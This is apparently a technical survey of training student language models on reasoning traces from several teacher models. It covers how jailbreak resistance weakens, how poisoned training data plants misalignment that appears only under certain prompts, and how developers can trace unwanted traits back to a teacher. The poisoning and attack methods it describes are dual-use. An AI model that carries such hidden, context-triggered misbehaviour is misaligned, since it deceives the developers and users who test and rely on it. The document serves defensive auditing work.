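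*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models and also found that R1's students were generally less safe than the models they were built from. The researchers added a line to each harmful request that imitated the start of a helpful reasoning trace. This attack succeeded 7.9% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% of the time on R1's 70-billion-parameter Llama student. DeepSeek built that student on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, not 3.1, so distillation may not explain the whole gap. A student built on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B became somewhat more resistant to the same attack, which fits the idea that distillation can reduce safety more in models that had more safety training beforehand.

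### Why a safer teacher doesn't always produce a safer student

Including refusals and safety reasoning in the training data does not always make the student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, even though only 3.1% of attempts to get around o1-mini's own safeguards succeeded. The paper suggests that distillation may have amplified the teacher's few weaknesses and made the students lose some of their earlier safety training. It also notes that a refusal results from a complex internal policy, and a student trained on the refusal alone may not learn when to refuse.

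Showing the student the reasoning behind a refusal should help with this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested the idea with seven teachers and six students. Each teacher read a harmful or harmless request together with the relevant safety policy, reasoned about it and responded. The researchers removed the policy, filtered out unsafe responses, and trained each student on the rest.

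Larger teachers wrote fewer unsafe responses to the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer. Sharing a base model with the teacher didn't guarantee a safer student. Differences between teachers persisted after reinforcement learning. Weak teachers clearly hurt student performance. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by 48% to 57%.

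Pathmanathan and Huang found that the students' unsafe responses were closer to what the original model would have written than their safe responses were. For many prompts that produced an unsafe response, most of the students' other attempts at the same prompt were safe. Both findings suggest that the students had learned safety reasoning but sometimes fell back on their old behaviour. The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Training taught the students a new way to respond to harmful requests, so their safe responses would differ more from the original model's even if the students never fell back on their old behaviour.

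The researchers also turned this into a safeguard that generates eight responses and keeps the one least like the original model's. On three safety tests, it cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average. Scores also fell by 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 11.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, though the researchers describe the effect on other abilities as minimal.

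The student can also write its own safety examples, which avoids the mismatch with an outside teacher. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs the student to refuse harmful requests, then trains it on its own responses. When two similar-sized models from different families wrote each other's safety data, the students lost some reasoning ability. Larger teachers from the student's own family didn't consistently give a better balance of safety and reasoning. A developer could therefore train the student on the pool's traces for reasoning and on its own text for refusals.

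### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, tested diluting bad training data with good data and found that this can hide misalignment without removing it. A few bad traces may therefore do harm even in a pool that is mostly good, as pools usually are. The paper builds on the finding that training on insecure code can make a model misaligned in general.

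In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip.

They also mixed insecure code with harmless chat replies. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered this only to 22.3%. The same reduction lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 43.3% to 31.2%.

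This matters for the earlier example, where one of four teachers has an unwanted trait and supplies a quarter of the traces. If that teacher writes mostly code, the student might look safe in conversation and misbehave only in programming tasks. But the insecure code in these experiments was deliberately bad throughout, and ordinary reasoning traces should carry a much weaker signal of the unwanted trait.

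Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless chat replies cut its rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt to 0.41%. However, Dubiński and colleagues note that in a study of Anthropic's own training, safety training removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests of agents.

### Whether reasoning traces help

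Another experiment in the same study tested whether reasoning traces reduce the problem. Qwen3-32B answered trivia questions wrongly on purpose, under a system prompt that described this as a game. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on these answers with the same system prompt, then asked it unrelated questions under that prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| What DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from | Misaligned answers |
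|---|---|
| Short wrong answers, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Longer wrong answers, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| The same longer answers, with the reasoning | 3.1% |

Adding reasoning to the training text lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The larger fall, from 18.4% to 6.3%, happened without any reasoning. Length may account for part of that fall, because the first set contained only answers of up to eight words, while the others had at least 20. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps because it gives the wrong answers an innocent explanation, namely that the user wanted them.

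Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B at all. After training on DeepSeek-V3.1's traces, it gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time, compared with 16.1% after training on that teacher's short answers. (The paper's main text describes a weaker benefit for Qwen3-32B, but its appendix reports none.)

The researchers also collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by how much they surprised the student. The more surprising sets generally caused more misalignment under the training prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate rose from 0.2% with the least surprising answers to 8.7% with the second most surprising, then dipped to 7.4%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. This pattern didn't appear when the training data lacked the prompt about a game.

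Subliminal learning, by contrast, is strongest between closely related models, so a developer can't assume that either a closely related model or a very different one is the safer teacher.

### When the teachers disagree

Teacher models from different companies may differ in which requests they refuse, how blunt they are, or what they say about contested political questions. Filtering traces for correct answers can't resolve these differences, because there is no reference answer to check against.

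The training loss does predict what a student would do if it fitted the pool perfectly. Suppose teacher *k* refuses a certain request with probability $r_k$ and wrote a share $P(k \mid c)$ of the examples with context *c*, which includes the system prompt and the subject. If the loss gives every example's decision equal weight, the student would refuse with probability

$$q(c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, r_k$$

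If the context doesn't indicate which teacher to imitate, the student's behaviour over many attempts averages that of its teachers. If three teachers contribute equally to the training data and two always refuse a request, the student would refuse it two-thirds of the time. It wouldn't necessarily compromise, for example by giving a partial answer.

The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, can turn this average into a majority vote. If the decision depends on one token and the temperature is *T*, the chance of refusing becomes

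$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T}+(1-q)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the student would refuse 80% of the time instead of 67%. At a temperature close to zero, it would always refuse.

Trace length can also affect which teacher the student follows, because a loss that weights every trace equally gives more weight to each token in a shorter trace, including its opening tokens. If two teachers supply equal numbers of traces, and one refuses in 100 tokens while the other answers in 1,000, the student would refuse about 91% of the time instead of 50%. The effect should be smaller when both teachers reason at length before deciding.

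When the context does reveal the teacher, as it could if a developer assigned teachers by subject or labelled their traces, the student can learn a different norm for each context. The closest evidence comes from the experiments that trained a model on both insecure code and harmless chat. The model behaved differently depending on the prompt, but the two sources covered different kinds of request. None of the studies discussed here trained a student on opposing answers to the same sensitive request, so the averages and majority votes above are predictions based on the training loss.

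A developer who wants consistent behaviour should choose the norms before training. One way is to remove refusals and opinions from the pooled traces and teach these separately, with examples from a single source.

### Students that give another model's name

Students sometimes identify themselves as another company's model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study, describes a model called Spark that identified itself as ChatGPT. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude under prompts designed to get around its safeguards. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (July 2026) covered many reports that the Chinese model Kimi had introduced itself as an Anthropic model, though according to the headline it no longer did so.

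*Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 (26.8%) named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic. Some models named different developers depending on how the researchers asked.

A wrong name does not prove that a developer copied another model, because a model can also pick up a famous name from web pages that quote other models' answers. Some developers have been accused of copying. Rowe (2026), in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, reports Anthropic's allegation that a campaign used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which looks more like an invention than a trace of any well-known teacher. One of the models that named DeepSeek came from TNG, which builds models by merging DeepSeek's own, so its answer was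 partly right.

A model's ability to name itself correctly is also weak evidence that it didn't learn from other models. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained heavily on output from GPT models, but it didn't have the highest score on the 2025 study's test for confused identity. The same study found that instruction tuning greatly reduced this confusion, so a developer can remove it without changing what the student learned from its teachers.

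Models can't reliably identify themselves even when they haven't been trained on another model's reasoning traces. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. They generally named the correct family but not the correct version or size. In ordinary chat products, the system prompt supplies this information.

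To keep a student trained on several teachers' traces from giving a teacher's name as its own, developers can remove or replace the teachers' names in the traces before training and state the student's own name in its system prompt. These steps do not affect the refusals, biases and other habits that the student learned from the same traces.

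## Checking a student trained on a pool

The most reliable way to find out which teacher caused a trait is to retrain the student, leaving out one teacher at a time. Attribution methods need far less computation, but they mostly identify which teacher's writing the student resembles, and researchers have hardly tested them on students with several teachers. Two methods from autumn 2026 search for traits that nobody thought to test for, but so far they have found only traits that researchers planted.

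### Records to keep

Before collecting traces, the developer should test each teacher for unwanted traits. The same tests later provide a baseline for the student.

Each trace needs a record of its teacher's name and exact version, the prompt, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the result of every filter. The version matters because the two releases of DeepSeek-R1 gave different results as teachers. The prompt matters because a request for concise reasoning may have removed the backtracking from Kimi K3's chemistry traces. If another model judged or rewrote the traces, the record should include that model too. Rejected traces should also be kept, so that someone can later check whether a filter introduced a bias that none of the teachers had.

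The developer should also keep a copy of the student from before training, because some attribution methods fail without it.

### Comparing the student with its teachers

The trained student, its untrained self and every teacher should all take the same tests. With four teachers, that makes six models.

| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Capability | Accuracy on the target task with one attempt and with several, plus a few unrelated abilities such as following instructions |
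| Style | Trace length, opening words, backtracking phrases, unfinished traces |
| Values | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, stereotyping, stated preferences, answers on contested subjects |

To compare styles, a developer can count how often each model uses each kind of step and measure the distance between the resulting distributions. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, did this for ten coding agents, using actions such as reading a file or running a test. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

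$$\text{JSD}(a,b) = H\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2}$$

where *H* is the entropy of a distribution in bits. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. An agent built on a student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 away from its teacher's agent, about half the distance between other pairs. Both agents were unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test. This is only one student and one teacher, but the measure would work just as well on labelled steps in reasoning traces.

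The values tests need several system prompts, because a trait may appear only under some of them. A reasonable set of conditions is no system prompt, the training prompt, the prompt planned for release, and one or two prompts that resemble parts of the pool, such as a request for code.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a student shows a preference it has picked up. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, passed animal preferences to students through reasoning traces on mathematics and common-sense questions. The students rarely showed the preference when asked about animals in the usual way, but showed it more often when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning. A student trained on a pool of reasoning traces should therefore be asked the values questions both with and without a request to reason first.

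### What a clean result means

Suppose a student gives 300 answers and none shows the unwanted trait. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 answers, this is about 1%. A model with that rate would show the trait 10,000 times in a million answers.

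| Answers without the trait | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so asking more of them would probably not have exposed the problem. Testing 300 different prompts once each also reveals more than testing three prompts 100 times each. A trait can remain in a model's activations after it disappears from the model's answers, as happened in the owl experiments.

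If the untrained student already shows a behaviour, the developer has to compare its rate before and after training. If the rate rises from 9% to 12%, with 300 answers from each model, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. Running many tests also produces false alarms. Among 50 behaviours that haven't changed, two or three will typically look different at the 5% level. The developer should repeat any test that shows a change, using fresh prompts.

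### Retraining without each teacher

Once a trait has turned up, the developer can look for its source by changing the pool. With four teachers, the full set of runs is:

- one with all four teachers;
- four that each leave out one teacher;
- four that each use a single teacher.

That makes nine runs, or 27 with three random seeds. *K* teachers need 2*K* + 1 runs per seed. A run on 5,000 traces took Yang and colleagues seven hours on eight H200 processors, so 27 such runs would take about eight days.

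The single-teacher runs are needed because two teachers may share a trait. The invented figures below show the percentage of answers with the trait, which is 1% for the untrained student.

| Training set | Only A has the trait | A and B both have it |
|---|---|---|
| All four teachers | 12 | 20 |
| Without A | 1 | 15 |
| Without B | 15 | 15 |
| Without C | 15 | 25 |
| Without D | 15 | 25 |
| A alone | 35 | 35 |
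| B alone | 1 | 35 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 |
| D alone | 1 | 1 |

If only teacher A passes on the trait, removing A's traces from the pool is enough to eliminate it. If A and B both pass it on, as students trained on each teacher alone would show, removing just one of them leaves most of the trait in place. In both cases, removing an unaffected teacher makes the trait more common because the affected traces become a larger share of the pool.

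If every run shows the trait, including all four single-teacher runs, the cause may be something the teachers share or the fine-tuning itself. A tenth run, which trains the student on its own correct traces, helps distinguish these causes. If the trait appears in that run too, the teachers are probably not the cause.

Leaving out a teacher makes the pool smaller, so the developer may want to replace the missing traces with extra ones from the remaining teachers. As in any comparison of pools, every run should have the same number of training steps. If the runs are being compared on capability, they should also cover the same problems.

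With many teachers, it can be quicker to divide the pool in half, see which half passes on the trait, and divide that half again. Twelve teachers would need 25 runs per seed under the full plan, but repeated halving finds a single source in about four rounds. Halving is less useful when several teachers contribute to the trait.

### When a small-scale version will do

A smaller model is often good enough for comparing the teachers' effects on capability. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models generally respond to a change in training data much as larger ones do, though very small models may not, and how closely the responses match depends heavily on the test. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) adds that a stand-in should have a similar architecture to the real model, because a different one can make attribution much worse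 even with about the same number of parameters.

A smaller model is a poor substitute for the real student when tracing hidden traits, because those traits often depend on the student's starting weights, which differ between sizes even within a model family. Training the real student on fewer traces is better. Low-rank fine-tuning suits this, since it passed on traits from 10,000 number lists when full fine-tuning didn't.

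The developer should first train the small version on the whole pool. If the trait doesn't appear, leaving out teachers at that scale can't reveal its source. If it does appear, small runs that leave out teachers can narrow down the possible sources, and one full-size run without the most likely source can confirm the result.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen to a student's test loss if training gave one trace slightly more weight. They use gradients from the finished student, so no retraining is necessary. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) scores a whole source by averaging over its examples. For teacher *k*, with traces $D_k$ and a set of test answers *V*, the score is

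$$I_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{z \in D_k} I(z, V)$$

If *V* consists of answers that show the unwanted trait, the score estimates how strongly an average trace from each teacher promoted that trait. But in the paper's small experiments, the scores tended to rank sources in the wrong order in several domains. The paper suggests that the estimates are unreliable when the training set is extremely small. Until there are larger tests, influence scores are better for choosing which teacher to leave out first than for identifying the one responsible.

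If the records are missing, the developer also has to work out which model wrote each trace. Clustering the traces by their gradients can do this when the teachers write very differently.

### Recognizing a teacher from the student's responses

Other methods examine text written by the finished student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) introduced SCOUT, which compares grammatical patterns and needs no access to either model's weights.

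1. The student and every candidate teacher answer the same prompts, usually 200.
2. A program replaces each word in the first 2,000 characters with its part of speech and counts every run of three, four or five tags.
3. SCOUT averages each candidate's counts into a profile and drops the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. It measures how far each of the student's responses is from each profile.
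5. It adjusts these distances for how close the other candidates are to the same profile.

Let $\delta_i(S,k)$ be the distance between student *S*'s response to prompt *i* and candidate *k*'s profile. The score is

$$Z(S,k) = \frac{1}{N\sigma_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\delta_i(S,k)-\mu_i(k)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the number of prompts, $\mu_i(k)$ is the other candidates' average distance from the profile on that prompt, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those distances. The lowest score wins. Without the adjustment, a candidate with a very ordinary style would look close to every student. If the two lowest scores are too similar, SCOUT gives no verdict.

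The patterns reflect habits a reader would recognize. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct numbers its steps in headings, Qwen3-8B keeps writing "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out articles and subjects.

Jang and colleagues first tried SCOUT on 12 public models that other teams had built from R1's students, mostly with further reinforcement learning. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on mathematics and conversation prompts alike. With only five mathematics prompts, it identified R1 for an average of 10.7 of the 12. The researchers then trained small students on about 1,000 responses from one teacher each. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 mathematics students and 15 out of 19 conversation students. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, it never named a wrong teacher.

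SCOUT is much less reliable when the candidates include closely related models. In another test, it identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models, but of only one after the researchers added R1's other students to the candidates. DistillDetect, the method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), still got six right. It measures how training changed the probability that the student gives to each candidate's text, so it needs a copy of the student from before distillation. On mathematics, it got all 12 of the public models right with that copy, but only three with a copy made after distillation. On conversation prompts, it got at most four right.

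### When several teachers contributed

These results say little about pools. The DistillDetect paper leaves students with several teachers to future work, and SCOUT names at most one teacher.

Jang and colleagues report one encouraging case with two known teachers. Dream-7B, a language model that doesn't write its text from left to right, learned partly from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was closer to both teachers than its base model was, and so were four later versions. A developer could measure the same shift for every teacher in a pool, but nobody has shown that the size of the shift reflects how many traces each teacher supplied.

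If a student learns from its teachers one after another, the last one can make the earlier ones hard to detect. Jang and colleagues trained copies of 18 single-teacher students on 800 responses from a different teacher, giving 36 cases. After 120 of these responses (15%), SCOUT identified the new teacher in 33 cases. In a separate test with 1,000 responses, they excluded the new teacher from the candidates once training ended. SCOUT then identified the original teacher in 6 of 18 cases, no better than chance, so failing to detect a teacher is not evidence that the student never learned from it.

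*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) presents ATLAS, which attributes each of a student's texts to a model family and reports each family's share. For a student trained on a pool, these shares are more suitable than the name of a single teacher. ATLAS identified the known teachers of distilled models, but each student tested had only one teacher. A 40% share would mean that 40% of the student's texts most resemble that family's writing, and the family's share of the training data could be different.

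All three methods identify the source of the student's writing, but a student could pick up its phrasing from one teacher and a trait, such as an unwanted preference, from another. If one model rewrote the whole pool, the student's phrasing might point to that model instead of the teachers.

### Tracing individual sentences

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace parts of a response separately. They take a response from the trained student and calculate how probable each sentence is under three models: the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student. For a sentence of *n* tokens, they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

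$$p = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

so long sentences don't score lower just because they are long. Two thresholds then sort the sentences into four types. If all three probabilities are within 0.1 of one another, the sentence is "shared". Otherwise, the label depends on whether the teacher and the untrained student differ by more than a second threshold, between 0.05 and 0.2. The invented examples below use 0.15.

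| Teacher | Untrained student | Trained student | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | From the teacher |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | From the student |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Boosted by training |

In three public models, sentences from the teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start. In the two smaller models, sentences from the teacher were more common in correct answers, and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones.

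To trace an unwanted trait, the developer can apply this method to the sentences that show it. If the student assigned those sentences high probability before training and the teacher didn't, the trait probably predates the training. If only the teacher assigned them high probability, the student more likely copied the trait. The method needs token probabilities from every teacher, so in practice the teachers have to be open models.

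There is limited evidence that the method can identify a teacher. Liu and colleagues tested one student of R1, with R1 and GPT-OSS-120B as candidate teachers. When they used GPT-OSS-120B, the wrong teacher, the method attributed fewer sentences to the teacher and more to the student. They don't report accuracy across many students.

The researchers also examined LIMO-v2, a model trained on 800 examples from teachers that included R1 and QwQ-32B in unknown proportions. For each teacher, they measured how much more common its sentences were in correct answers than in wrong ones, and added this up over the first 400 sentences. On GPQA Diamond, the total was 9.41 for R1 and 7.66 for QwQ-32B, and on AIME 2024 it was 7.09 for R1 and 7.88 for QwQ-32B. They tentatively suggest that R1's traces helped more with science.

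That reading is doubtful. They set the second threshold separately for each pairing, and on GPQA Diamond it was stricter for QwQ than for R1, which alone could lower QwQ's score. They also compared the student with one teacher at a time, so a sentence that both teachers would have written can count for both. For a pool, it would be better to score each sentence under all the teachers with one threshold and leave it unassigned when the top two scores are close.

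### SALVE: turning a dataset into a prompt

SALVE, the tool that Hu and colleagues used to recover teachers' instructions from number lists, looks for a system prompt that would make a model not trained on the dataset write similar text, in the hope that the prompt describes what the dataset teaches. Unlike the methods so far, SALVE doesn't require a known trait or list of teachers.

Suppose a model wrote the dataset under a hidden prompt *s\**. The same model's expected loss on that data under another prompt *s* is

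$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[H(p_{s^*})\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s)\bigr]$$

where $p_s$ is the distribution of the model's responses to *x* under prompt *s*. The first term doesn't depend on *s*. The second is never negative, and is zero when *s* is the hidden prompt, so no other prompt can fit better. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search.

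1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them to predict the dataset, while the model's weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. It builds the wording a sentence at a time. In each round it tries 64 continuations, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the animal. Of the eight other prompt-search methods they tried, seven never found the animal and one found it in 7 of 20 attempts. When they diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to find the animal at about the same level of dilution at which students began to acquire the preference.

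SALVE also worked on ordinary preference data that the researchers had selected to make students flattering or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while randomly selected data almost always produced generic prompts. But some attempts missed the trait, including one on the flattery data that produced a prompt containing only a film recommendation. Another prompt described flattery but also contained an invented remark about carbohydrates. A developer should therefore run SALVE several times and treat the prompts as hypotheses to test.

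SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a change to its activations instead of an instruction. In about a third of those runs, SALVE evaluated a prompt that named the animal but selected a more general one that fitted the data better.

The same could happen with reasoning traces. The prompt that best fits a pool might just be an instruction to work carefully and at length, because that is the most obvious thing the traces share. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting mixed data into parts and finding a prompt for each. For a pool, the natural split is by teacher, then by subject.

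### STIFLE: looking for what stays the same

STIFLE, a method from Egan and colleagues, is based on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, while different tasks teach different skills. The developer has one teacher produce datasets for several tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. The developer then uses STIFLE to look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy.

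Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights caused by dataset *j*, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and *S* the covariance of the changes. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

When the changes in different directions are uncorrelated, this estimate weights each direction by its mean change divided by its variance. For example, if three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a trait direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction, the average change is six times as large for the skill. But the ratio of mean to variance is 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait dominates the estimate.

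To see what the direction does, the developer changes how much of it a fine-tuned model contains:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and α = 1 removes the whole component along the direction. Much larger values push the model far in the opposite direction, which can make the trait easy to notice.

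Egan and colleagues tested this with ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to the tenth. Some value of α up to 1 removed the animal preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. At values of roughly 5 to 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer would have noticed the preference without having thought to test for it.

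The experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with small LoRA adapters, and each trait was an animal preference set by the same instruction on all tasks. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait. With reasoning traces, the most consistent change might just be the habit of writing a trace.

It can also miss a trait that comes through in only some of the datasets. Egan and colleagues consider this largely harmless, because the student wouldn't acquire such a trait reliably. The experiments on conditional misalignment suggest otherwise, since a model can look safe in conversation and still misbehave when asked for code. Egan and colleagues leave traits that appear only under certain conditions to future work.

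A developer would also have to run STIFLE on each teacher separately, because a trait that only one teacher has won't be consistent across the whole pool. With four teachers and ten tasks, this would take 40 small fine-tuning runs, more than the 27 needed to trace a known trait by leaving teachers out.
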